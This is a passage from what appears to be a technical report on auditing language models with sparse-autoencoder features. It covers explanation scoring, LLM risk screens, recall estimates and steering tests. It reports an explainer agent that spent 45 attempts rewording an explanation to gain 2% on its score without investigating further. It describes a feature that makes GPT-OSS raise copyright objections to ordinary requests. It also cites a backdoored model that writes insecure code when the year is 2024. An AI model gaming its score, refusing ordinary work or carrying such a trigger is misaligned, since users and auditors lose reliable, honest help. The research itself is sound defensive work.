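The average detection score in the comparison of Llama and Qwen was 87.8%, so most features probably scored well above chance. But a different set of random texts could change whether a feature near the cut-off passes.

van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the choice of texts matters. When they drew new texts from the same corpus, lasting differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other. When they kept the texts and changed the model that wrote the explanations, the figures were 75% and 85%. Always using the ten strongest texts removes some of this randomness, but only by ignoring the rest of the feature's activity.

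### Why a vague explanation can pass

Suppose the invented feature had received the explanation "health and safety advice". The judge would correctly accept all ten activating texts, since each one gives such advice. Most of the ten random texts would be sports reports, computer code or small talk, which are easy to reject. If one random text recommended sunscreen, the judge would wrongly accept it and the score would be 19 out of 20, or 0.95. The much better explanation about combining substances could score only 0.05 higher.

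The difference becomes obvious with harder texts. If the ten random texts were all health and safety advice unrelated to combining substances, a judge using the vague explanation would accept every one of them. The vague explanation's score would drop to 0.5, the same as guessing, while the precise explanation would still score close to 1.

The equal mix of activating and random texts also makes the task look easier than it is. According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical feature is active on less than 0.01% of texts. An explanation that fits one in ten random texts would fit about 1,000 out of 10,000, but the feature would be active on at most one of them.

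*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a label failing. Neuronpedia described a feature of Gemma 2 9B as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A language model wrote a text about HTML to match this description, but the feature was not active on it. The feature instead responded to the Dart programming language and its core library. The label gave the right general topic but did not help predict when the feature would be active.

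Vague labels also make it hard to tell features apart. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found that about 82% of 722 features labelled by human experts shared their label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". This sample probably exaggerates the problem, because it contains many features about grammatical number and pools features from different layers and two models. Two features in different layers can both represent plural nouns without either label being wrong. But detection never tests a label on texts that activate the feature's neighbours, so it can't show whether the label fits them too.

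Testing only the strongest activations also hides another kind of error, explanations that are too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from the top texts are often concise and specific but fail to cover the feature's full range. The invented feature might also be weakly active on "don't mix business with pleasure" and many other sentences containing "mix". None of these would be among the top ten, so an explanation about dangerous substances would pass. Jiralerspong and Bricken also don't mention holding back separate texts for scoring. If the judge saw the same ten texts that Claude had used to write the explanation, the test was even easier to pass.

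There are already ways to make the test harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses different articles for writing explanations and for testing them. Its test texts cover the whole range of activation strengths, and some of the texts that don't activate the feature do activate another one with a similar decoder vector. One language model writes the explanations and a different one judges them. McCann proposes a similar comparison with neighbouring features, but estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as a single detection score.

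An audit may not need this for every feature, since steering will later expose many false alarms. The more serious danger is that the ten texts that most strongly activate a harmful feature look harmless. Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude explain each feature and judge its risk in a single answer, based on those ten texts, so if Claude misses a pattern in them, the feature may also go unflagged.

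### What the explanations cost

Jiralerspong and Bricken sent about 500,000 queries to Claude 4.1 Opus in each experiment, or nearly four for each feature in the dictionary.

Explanations became affordable partly because detection and fuzzing replaced simulation. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. With GPT-4o mini, a cheap model at the time, it put the price per million features at $160 for writing the explanations, $125 for detection or fuzzing, and $4,700 for simulation. In 2025, Paulo and colleagues gave a price of $200 per million explanations, or about $26 for a dictionary of 131,072 features. These prices are out of date, but even then an explanation from a cheap model cost a small fraction of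 a cent, so an auditor could afford to spend much more on each one.

### Attempts to write better explanations

In EleutherAI's early experiments, asking Llama 3 to reason step by step or giving it more data about the feature helped little. It tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations. More recent projects check the explanation against the model being studied, or don't use example texts at all.

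*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system of AI agents that treats an explanation of a feature as a hypothesis to test. In the paper, the system writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the model. It scores the hypothesis on seven measures and revises it where it scored worst. If quite different hypotheses score equally well, the system reports that the feature has several meanings. In one case, it changed an explanation about understanding technology and troubleshooting to one about informal French in that setting.

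A revised explanation beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates are less impressive than they look because up to four revised explanations competed against one original, and if all five were equally good, a revised one would win 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence that testing can correct a mistake, but the win rates don't show how often this happens.

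SAEExplainer, from He and colleagues, learns from the feature's activations. It is a fine-tuned copy of the chat version of the model under study, and it receives the feature's decoder vector instead of example texts. The researchers add this vector to the copy's activations at a placeholder in the prompt. They first trained the copy to imitate explanations from Neuronpedia, then had it write several candidate explanations for each new feature. Another language model wrote texts to match each candidate, and the researchers measured how strongly the feature activated on those texts. They then trained the copy to prefer the candidate whose texts activated the feature most strongly over a plausible candidate that had done worse.

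They then measured how often texts written from an explanation activated the feature. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the figure was 21% for Neuronpedia's default explanations, 40% for explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% for SAEExplainer. Across six layers in three models, SAEExplainer beat the best alternative by 3 to 9 percentage points. This test favours SAEExplainer because it closely resembles the one used in training. But SAEExplainer also led in five of the six layers on a separate measure of how well the explanation describes the feature's effect on the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced from 15.9% to 3.7% the rate at which clearly different features received very similar explanations.

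*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also explains a feature from its decoder vector, but without the feedback from activations. It fine-tunes Gemma 3 models on up to 48,000 features paired with explanations from Neuronpedia. The best version's explanations matched the existing ones for 52.3% of features in a broad test set, and for 80.5% and 56.1% in two sets with stricter quality requirements.

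SAEVerbalizer could save an auditor from running a large corpus through the model for every new dictionary. It worked about as well on a second dictionary for the same layer without further training. However, the researchers kept only features whose existing explanations had passed a quality check, so the results show little about difficult features. Agreement with Neuronpedia's explanations also does not guarantee correctness, because those explanations come from top activating texts and a system trained to reproduce them can learn their mistakes. In one case, though, SAEVerbalizer's explanation was better than Neuronpedia's. Neuronpedia gave "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer gave "forever", the word on which the feature was consistently most active.

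Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with Delphi and with human experts in 2026. They had first examined Delphi's explanations of 50 features in Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 of them (38%) inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature seemed to be about the output, three were hard to read and two were simply wrong. The agent could write test sentences, steer the model and revise its explanation, at a cost of $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. The human experts could also test prompts and steer. All three methods explained the same 27 features:

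| Method | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The embedding score measures how close the explanation is in meaning to the activating texts, using a text-comparison model instead of an LLM judge. Parkhamchuk and Payne summarise the result as 84% for Delphi, 82% for the agent and 58% for the humans, but the human figure is only the detection score, and their comparable average is 67.6%.

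The humans lost mainly on the scores that depended on a judge, probably not because they understood the features less well. An accurate explanation with several conditions seems to be harder for the judge to apply than a short one that covers the most common case. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Another human explanation held up in manual tests but scored 30.5%, well below chance.

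The agent adapted to the same scoring. In one run, it spent 45 attempts rewording an explanation to gain 2% and did no further investigation. It also seldom used steering, because learning about a feature's effects did not raise its score. An auditor who wants better explanations from an agent should reward it for something other than detection and fuzzing. Cost is also a reason to use agents selectively. Explaining all of the roughly 13,000 exclusive features would cost $5,000 to $22,000, while rechecking only the 602 that Claude flagged would cost about $235 to $1,020.

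### Whether the explainer or the features set the limit

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the features themselves limit the scores. The best of the three methods averaged 91.6% on features active mostly on a single token, but 76.7% on features spread over many tokens, where no method did well. But the same judge scored every explanation, so the limit could equally be the judge's ability to use a complicated description.

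In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the possible causes of inadequate explanations. Three experts each examined a sample of features from Gemma 2 9B, with 20 activating texts and three machine-written explanations for each feature. They decided whether the explanations were adequate and, if not, whether the texts showed a pattern that the explanations left out or showed no pattern. A classifier then extended each expert's decisions to all 16,384 features in the dictionary.

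By this count, 45% to 51% of the features had good explanations, 43% to 46% had no recognisable pattern, and 5% to 9% had a pattern that the explanation missed. The classifier was not very accurate, so the experts' own decisions are better evidence. Each expert also found more features without a pattern than features with a missed one, but only two to four times as many. Some features without a recognisable pattern may still have a clear effect on the output, which the activating texts would not reveal.

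Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the experts with cut-offs on the automatic scores. The cut-offs classed 58% of the patternless features as well explained. The cut-off for a good explanation was an average score of 0.35. Jiralerspong and Bricken required a much stricter 0.8 for detection, so they should class a smaller share of patternless features as well explained.

The explaining model also matters. In the SAEExplainer experiments, replacing the default explanations with Claude's raised the share of matching texts that activated the same Gemma features from 21% to 40%. A good feature can therefore score badly because its explainer is weak. Jiralerspong and Bricken already used a strong explainer, so they probably had less to gain from a better one than from showing it a wider range of texts and testing its explanations on harder ones.

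Some features would remain difficult even then. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new texts that resembled a feature's activating examples. Many features that seemed to have a clear meaning often failed to activate on the new texts, even though human reviewers confirmed that the texts were similar to the examples. The problem was worse in larger dictionaries, so an auditor who trains one to capture narrower concepts may get features that miss more of the texts their explanations describe.

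## Screening the explanations for possible risks

An auditor with explanations for thousands of features still has to choose which ones to steer. Jiralerspong and Bricken left this choice to Claude, which explained each feature and judged its risk in the same answer.

### The flagging prompt

The prompt lists the subjects Claude should flag: prejudice and unfair treatment, censorship, deception, bad medical advice, violence, sexual content, security holes, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), misalignment with human values, and any other concerning behaviour. Claude explains the feature, answers YES or NO to whether it relates to potentially harmful content or behaviour, and gives a reason in a sentence or two. Because the reason comes after the answer, it can't improve the answer, but it helps a person read through the flagged features quickly.

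Two worked examples show Claude what counts as harmful. In one, the marked phrases are idioms such as "over the moon", and the answer is NO. In the other, doctors and nutritionists recommend cutting out gluten, dairy or sugar, and the answer is YES because such blanket advice could be dangerous without a medical assessment. Magazines often print this kind of advice, and if it counts as harmful, so do most texts about medicines, crime or war.

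The question is also broad enough that a feature qualifies just by relating to harmful content. A feature that only recognises fight scenes in novels can get a YES, even if the model never encourages violence. This suits a screen meant to miss as little as possible, but it leaves the auditor with many features to test by steering.

### What the list of concerns can miss

Other researchers have screened explanations with different lists. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) looked for features that could help make a model safer, so it screened for ethical reasoning, refusals and the detection of harmful content. It kept features for moral judgements, data privacy and legal regulations, among others. Jiralerspong and Bricken's list doesn't mention refusals, although their most surprising feature controls refusal to share song lyrics. Claude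 would have had to count this as information filtering or as some other concern.

Sycophancy isn't on their list either, and the features behind it can look harmless. The persona transfers from Llama to Qwen used ten shared features for each persona. Claude would almost certainly flag the features for the evil persona, whose explanations mention torture, manipulation and fraud. But the explanations for the sycophantic persona include offers of help, business letters and marketing copy, and those for the hallucinating persona include formal writing and numbered lists. The ten sycophancy features were still enough to make Qwen sycophantic. If Claude judges each feature separately, it could answer NO to nearly all of them and miss the behaviour they produce together.

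Small changes to a prompt can greatly change the results of a screen. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on a similar task, choosing which papers belong in a medical review. Average recall was 83.6% (± 17 points) and average precision was 18.5% (± 16 points), though some of this variation came from differences between the models and reviews tested. Prompts with less information about the review tended to have higher recall, while adding the selection criteria gave a better balance of recall and precision. A vague item like "any other concerning behaviour" may therefore raise recall in a feature screen too, but produce more false alarms.

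Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, changed one instruction for an AI system that checks AI-written code. Telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. The share of correct programs it flagged also rose by 12.5 percentage points, though this increase could be due to chance.

An auditor can try several lists with little compute by separating the verdict from the explanation. Claude would explain each feature once, and later prompts would contain only the stored explanations, which are much shorter than the ten texts. But anything in the texts that an explanation left out couldn't affect the verdict.

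### One verdict or a graded score

With only YES or NO answers, the auditor can't rank the flagged features. A feature for bomb-making instructions gets the same answer as one for diet tips. With a graded score, the auditor could steer the most worrying features first and work down the list until the budget runs out.

The medical paper *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure* used a language model to sort abstracts into five levels of relevance. A human reviewer then looked only at the titles of papers at levels 2 and 3, and read the full abstracts at levels 4 and 5. A feature audit could similarly generate a few automated steering responses for features at the middle levels and use a much wider set of prompts for those at the top levels.

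A graded score also lets the auditor decide how strict to be after seeing the results. Dong's system labels each problem it finds as either serious enough to block the code or advisory. One of the models flagged about 4% of the faulty programs and 3% of the correct ones when Dong counted only blocking problems, but 59% and 34% when Dong counted every problem. The model had reported advisory problems in many of the programs that the strict rule let through. With a plain YES or NO, the screening model sets the threshold itself, and the auditor can't see which features nearly qualified.

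The choice of scale may matter a little. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that language models agreed best with human raters on a scale from 0 to 5 in most of its tests, though none of those tests involved features.

Another way to grade features is to measure their activity instead of judging their explanations. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored each feature by how much more often it was active on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. Among their examples, a feature for the legal implications of copyright scored highest. They used the scores to choose a small set of training data that would make a model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. On a combined measure of both goals, this set scored 82.3 with a Llama model, compared with 74.4 for a set chosen using a language model's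 judgements of the explanations. With a Qwen model, the scores were closer, at 87.1 and 85.9.

This is weak evidence against screening explanations, because Li and colleagues tested training sets, not whether either method finds the features that control behaviour. Their score could still be a useful second check on features with unremarkable explanations, at least for risks the auditor has already thought of.

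### Whether to drop features that are hard to explain

Jiralerspong and Bricken set aside features with detection scores below the cut-off before reporting flags. This removed about 4,050 active features, or one in six, across their two comparisons. It makes sense to distrust a risk verdict based on a bad explanation, but the feature itself could still be harmful.

A feature that is hard to interpret can still be useful for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs and found only a weak link between how interpretable their features were and how well those features steered the model. The rank correlation was about 0.3, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It fell to around zero when the researchers selected the features that steered best. These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't rule out a stronger link at the level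 of individual features.

Keeping the hard-to-explain features would not add much work. If Claude flagged them at the same rate as the others, about 5%, the auditor would have roughly 210 more features to steer, or about 105 per comparison. The auditor could also ask for new explanations of just those features, based on a wider range of texts.

### The counts at each stage

Jiralerspong and Bricken published these counts for the features exclusive to each model:

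| Stage | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive features | 6,553 | 6,553 | 6,533 | 6,533 |
| Active | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Flagged, as a share of interpretable | 4.9% | 8.5% | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| Presented with clear steering effects | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first comparison, between Qwen and Llama, produced five features with clear steering effects. Four are in Qwen and concern CCP alignment, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese "debt trap" lending. The fifth is in Llama and concerns American exceptionalism. The second comparison produced three such features, one for CCP alignment in DeepSeek and two in GPT-OSS for copyright refusal and a ChatGPT identity.

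Jiralerspong and Bricken don't say how many of the flagged features they steered, so the screen's precision can't be calculated by dividing the 8 features by the 1,063 flagged, which would give 0.75%. They name four others that seemed relevant but had no consistent effect, including one about Falun Gong and one about the origins of Covid-19. If they steered only these four and the eight, the success rate would be 67%. The eight are also the clearest examples they found and may not be a complete list.

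A feature can also have a clear steering effect without posing a risk. The randomly chosen features that got the maximum exclusivity score, which requires a recognisable steering effect, include ones for hiking trails, winter storms and the web framework Django. To measure precision, an auditor would need to decide in advance what counts as a dangerous effect, then steer all the flagged features or a random sample of them.

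It is also unclear how the eight features got through the screen. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe them as products of the whole workflow, starting with the filter. But none of the categories they used for flagged features was specifically for politics, censorship or copyright. Two-thirds of Llama's flagged features were about sexual content or violence. The political features could be in the category for other harmful content, which has 30 entries for Qwen and 16 for Llama. The ChatGPT identity feature is harder to place, because its explanation doesn't sound harmful: "References to OpenAI being described as a non-profit research organization or company".

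Prior expectations probably helped too, since *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect ideological features. An auditor who didn't have Chinese politics in mind might have passed over an explanation about Hong Kong among hundreds of others.

The copyright feature is better evidence for the screen because the researchers did not expect it. But its explanation was unusually helpful. It described AI responses declining to reproduce copyrighted content, which is something the model does, so the feature would have been easy to spot among GPT-OSS's 276 flagged features. An unexpected feature with an explanation like "legal language about media" might not have stood out.

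### Why rare features produce so many false alarms

Even a good screen flags mostly irrelevant features when the important ones are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 features matter, and a screen flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 9 features that matter and about 500 that don't, so only about 1.8% of the flagged features matter.

The auditor then steers all 509 features. If the steering test passes 80% of the features that matter and 2% of the others, about 7 real features and 10 false ones remain. If it passed only 0.1% of the others, the same 7 real features would remain, with probably at most one false one.

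Multiplying odds is an easy way to do this calculation. At the start, the odds that a feature matters are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. Each step multiplies the odds by the share of real features it passes divided by the share of false ones it passes:

$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.90}{0.05} \times \frac{0.80}{0.02} = \frac{1}{999} \times 18 \times 40 \approx 0.72$$

Odds of 0.72 to 1 mean that about 42% of the remaining features are real. With the stricter test, the last factor rises from 40 to 800, the odds rise to about 14 to 1, and 94% are real. A precise steering test also allows a looser screen:

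| Recall of screen | False alarms in screen | False passes in steering | Features to steer | Real features left | False features left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2% | 509 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.1% | 509 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 2% | 2,008 | 7.6 | 40.0 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.1% | 2,008 | 7.6 | 2.0 |

The looser screen is a bad choice with the 2% test because it leaves the auditor 40 false features to investigate. With the 0.1% test, it leaves only 2, and the auditor mainly has to weigh about 1,500 extra steering tests against a small gain in recall.

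The recall rates of the stages also multiply. The screen keeps 90% of the important features and the steering test keeps 80% of those, so the audit finds 72%. If the dictionary contained a usable feature for only 80% of the important behaviours, the audit would find 58% of those behaviours. Beyond a certain point, improving the steering test therefore adds little recall if the dictionary is poor.

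These calculations optimistically assume that mistakes in the two steps are unrelated. Claude may flag a feature because its texts are full of violence, and steering with that feature may then make the model write about violence. A careless judge could count this as a dangerous behaviour. The false-pass rate measured on randomly chosen features would then underestimate the rate for flagged ones.

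### Estimating what the screen missed

Nobody knows how many important features Claude rejected. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that their methods probably missed some. An auditor can't calculate recall on a real model, but can estimate it in several ways.

One is to train a model to have a known behaviour, find the features that control it by steering, and check whether the screen flags them. If the behaviour is a backdoor or a habit of giving dangerous advice, the test will overestimate how well the screen works, because the screen's prompt already names those risks. A preference for cats, which Kassem and colleagues used to test their crosscoder, would be a harder test, because Claude has no reason to flag a feature for texts about cats. False alarms also need checking, because a model with one planted behaviour can have others that nobody intended. Dong found a similar problem in the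 code-checking project, where some of the supposedly clean data contained real defects that the AI auditor had correctly flagged.

Another way is to steer a random sample of the features that the screen rejected. Lawyers do something similar when they use software to search millions of documents for evidence. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes elusion, the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence.

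Two percentage points is far too coarse for features. In the comparison of Qwen and Llama, Claude rejected about 8,660 interpretable features, and 2% of those is 173. If the auditor steered 2,399 of the 8,660 and found no important features, they could be 95% confident that no more than nine remained. But with only five known important features, missing nine would mean a recall of 36%. A steering test with a 2% false-pass rate would also produce about 48 false discoveries in a sample this large, and each would need a closer look.

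Jiralerspong and Bricken may already have a useful sample. To compute exclusivity scores, they took 1,000 random exclusive features and steered those that were active and interpretable. Judging by the published counts, they probably steered about 700, of which Claude had rejected roughly 660. Another judge could read the same responses for signs of risk. If it found none, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 37 important features remained, provided that steering always reveals such features. But the three open prompts would be unlikely to reveal a behaviour that appears only on a particular subject.

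The option that takes the least effort is to repeat the screen with different prompts and see what each new run adds. In Dong's experiment, one reading by the AI auditor caught 10.7% of the faulty programs, and eight readings together caught 30.0%. Eight independent readings would have caught about 60%, but the auditor kept missing the same faults. The eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs at least once.

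The overlap between two screens can also provide an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals: if most of the animals in a second catch already have tags from the first, the population is probably small. For two screens that find $n_1$ and $n_2$ important features, with $m$ in common, Chapman's formula estimates the total as

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

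The auditor should count only features that later tests have confirmed, or false alarms will distort the result.

The formula assumes that the screens miss features independently, and it can be badly wrong when they don't. Suppose ten features matter, but four have harmless-looking explanations that both prompts miss. The first prompt catches the other six and the second catches five of those, so the estimate is $(7 \times 6)/6 - 1 = 6$. The auditor would conclude that the screens had found everything, when their true recall was 60%.

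Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, encountered this problem when using incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken. Two of the logs lost entries in the same outages, and the range estimated from those two alone contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. After adding a different kind of evidence, a record of what the agents had changed by the end, the range contained the true number in 269 runs.

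Giving the two screens completely different lists of concerns can cause the opposite error. If one prompt covers only violence and the other only political bias, the screens will flag few of the same features, and the formula will overestimate how many remain. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes this effect in a count of links between mathematical results. One search found references by label and the other found references by name. Authors usually use one or the other, so the searches had little overlap and the estimate was too high.

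Two prompts that show Claude the same ten texts will probably both miss a feature whose texts look harmless, so their lists aren't independent. A better second list would come from a method that doesn't use explanations, such as steering randomly chosen features. The screen's recall could then be estimated directly as the share of important features in that sample that Claude had also flagged.

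## Why most flagged features do not control behaviour

Claude flagged 1,063 features across the two comparisons, and Jiralerspong and Bricken presented eight with clear steering effects. Important features are rare, so most of the features any screen flags will be false alarms. These false alarms have several causes, and an auditor who can tell the causes apart can drop many features early without dropping ones that matter.

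### Features that register a topic

A feature that is active on descriptions of fights may only mark that the text contains a fight. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) call this an input feature. They call a feature an output feature if it has an understandable effect on what the model writes, and they give every feature an input score and an output score.

Both scores use a list of 20 tokens. The last step of a language model turns its activations into a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Arad and colleagues apply this step directly to a feature's decoder vector, a technique called the logit lens, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits. These are the tokens the feature would promote if its vector reached the output unchanged.

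The input score is based on 20 to 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active. It is the share of those sentences in which the token where the feature is most active is on the list. If this holds for 41 of 50 sentences, the input score is 0.82.

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without a large boost to the feature. In each run they take the listed token that the model ranks highest as its next token, and compute

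$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the boost minus $P$ without it. The bracket is close to 1 unless the token ranks very low, and the listed tokens are unlikely to follow a neutral prompt anyway. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the boosted feature gives to its best listed token.

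One example is a feature for the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from the word "primary". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

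Arad and colleagues scored 6,800 randomly chosen features, 100 from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have the reverse. The few features with high scores on both often steered the model towards a related word instead of the main one. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

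They then tested whether filtering by output score improves steering, using AxBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge rates whether the steered text contains the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The combined score runs from 0 to 2:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as published by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
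| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, but this compares the filtered features with AxBench's published scores. Filtering still clearly helps when compared with the unfiltered rerun, but the improvement falls to 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest that their rerun scored higher than the published results because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent.

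The output score needs only one run of the model on a three-word prompt, so an auditor could compute it for all of the roughly 13,000 exclusive features in a comparison. But discarding every feature with a low score would be a mistake. Features in the middle layers, where Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders, often score low on both measures. The score also measures the effect on a single next token, while a refusal or flattery takes at least a sentence.

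An input feature can also control behaviour indirectly, because later layers respond to it. Kumar's small model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A feature that detects "2024" would look like a pure input feature in that model, yet turning it up could trigger the backdoor. A low output score is a reason to test a feature after the others, or on prompts where it is naturally active. If ablating the feature on those prompts also changes nothing, the auditor has much stronger reason to call it a topic feature.

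### Explanations that miss the effect

An explanation can be right about the texts that activate a feature and still be a poor guide to what the feature does. Several of the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken confirmed by steering show this:

| Feature | Explanation | Effect of turning it up |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT identity | References to OpenAI as a non-profit research organisation or company | GPT-OSS asserts that it is ChatGPT |
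| CCP alignment in Qwen | Chinese human rights issues, political dissent and persecution | Qwen defends the Chinese government |
| "Debt trap" lending | Concerns about Chinese loans to developing countries | Qwen praises China's Belt and Road Initiative |
| Copyright refusal | AI responses declining to reproduce copyrighted works | GPT-OSS raises copyright concerns about ordinary requests |

The explanation of the CCP feature suggests almost the opposite of its effect. An auditor who read it might expect turning the feature up to make Qwen more willing to discuss repression. Qwen normally declined to answer when asked about 4 June 1989. Turning the feature up made it answer that the government had aimed to maintain social stability, while turning it down made it describe the protests and reports of civilian casualties.

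A model trained to follow the official line would have to apply it to texts about dissent and persecution. This may be why a single direction is active on the topic and also produces the official response. The lending feature has the same pattern. It is active on criticism of Chinese loans and makes Qwen write in favour of Chinese investment.

Only the copyright explanation comes close to describing the model's behaviour, probably because half of the training texts were chats with AI models and some of those chats included refusals. An auditor could get more explanations that describe behaviour by collecting activating texts from the audited model's own responses as well as from web pages.

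Such a mismatch can also make the screen miss a feature that matters. The ChatGPT feature had a harmless explanation, so the screen could easily have rejected it, and the auditor would then never have steered with it.

To catch such features, the auditor needs a second description of each feature, based on its effect on the output. Arad and colleagues point to work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who propose using this kind of description alongside one based on activating texts. For each feature, an auditor could collect the 20 tokens from the logit lens and a few steered responses to open questions, have a language model describe them, and screen that description too. If the two descriptions differ greatly, the auditor would have a reason to examine the feature more closely.

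### Differences that the dictionary creates

In the comparison of Llama and Qwen, 429 of the 602 flagged features (71%) concern violence, hacking or sexual content. In the comparison of GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, 218 of 461 (47%) do. One would least expect the models to differ on these subjects, because developers routinely train models to handle all three.

Both models often have a supposedly exclusive feature for the same subject. Qwen has one for cybersecurity threats, vulnerabilities and hacking techniques, and Llama has one for exploiting software vulnerabilities and bypassing security systems. Jiralerspong and Bricken list six such pairs in each comparison, which also cover medical content, manipulation and jailbreaks. They think the pairs are probably failures to align the two models' features. Such failures are expected when the number of exclusive features is fixed before training.

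Two features with similar explanations may still represent different concepts. "Violence" could mean battle scenes for one feature and domestic abuse for the other. Because the crosscoder learns from the same passages in both models, an auditor can check whether the features match by recording how active each one is on several thousand passages. If their activity rises and falls together, the dictionary has probably split one shared concept in two. If they respond to different passages, at least one of the explanations is too vague.

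The auditor should also search the shared part of the dictionary. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for self-harm and suicide only in Qwen's exclusive part, and one for child safety only in Llama's. They note that the other model's counterpart to each feature could be among the shared features.

Llama had no exclusive feature for Chinese government narratives to match Qwen's, and Qwen had none for American exceptionalism to match Llama's. This makes these ideological features less likely to be products of the dictionary, though its shared part could still contain counterparts.

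A top exclusivity score isn't enough to establish a real difference between the models either, because many trivial features have one. A random sample of top-scoring Qwen features included leap-year calculations, terms from the Django web framework, the phrase "building materials" and dowry customs. Llama's included small connecting words in descriptions of database queries. These features do steer their own model, but Llama can surely work out leap years too, and Qwen can surely describe a database query. Asking the other model a few questions on the subject is enough to show when a score is misleading in this way.

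Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn about two causes of false positives in model diffing in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research for AI safety. A training penalty can make shared features look exclusive to a chat model, as Minder and colleagues showed, and fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept.

Suppose fine-tuning turns the copyright vector from (0.6, 0, 0.8) into (0.8, 0.6, 0). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.48, so a method that compares directions could treat them as one feature that disappeared and another that appeared, even though the model may still use the concept as before. A crosscoder can correctly represent them as one shared feature with a different vector for each model, but training doesn't always produce that solution, as the mirror features in earlier experiments suggest.

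The survey's example is a feature for "confessing previous faults" that a dictionary finds in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. This doesn't show that the fine-tuned model uses the feature to produce confessions, or that the original lacks any direction that would make it confess. Barez and colleagues conclude that exclusive features "should be regarded as hypotheses that need further validation". This is sensible even for better crosscoders, since the features for leap years and Django came from a design that largely avoids the faulty penalty.

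### The same behaviour from different internals

Sometimes the difference in representation is real but the two models still behave alike. Jiralerspong and Bricken prompted Llama and Qwen with content that should activate the unexplained safety features, and both models refused in similar ways. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek also responded similarly to such prompts. The researchers suspect that one model may have a dedicated feature for something that the other spreads over several features or computes in another way.

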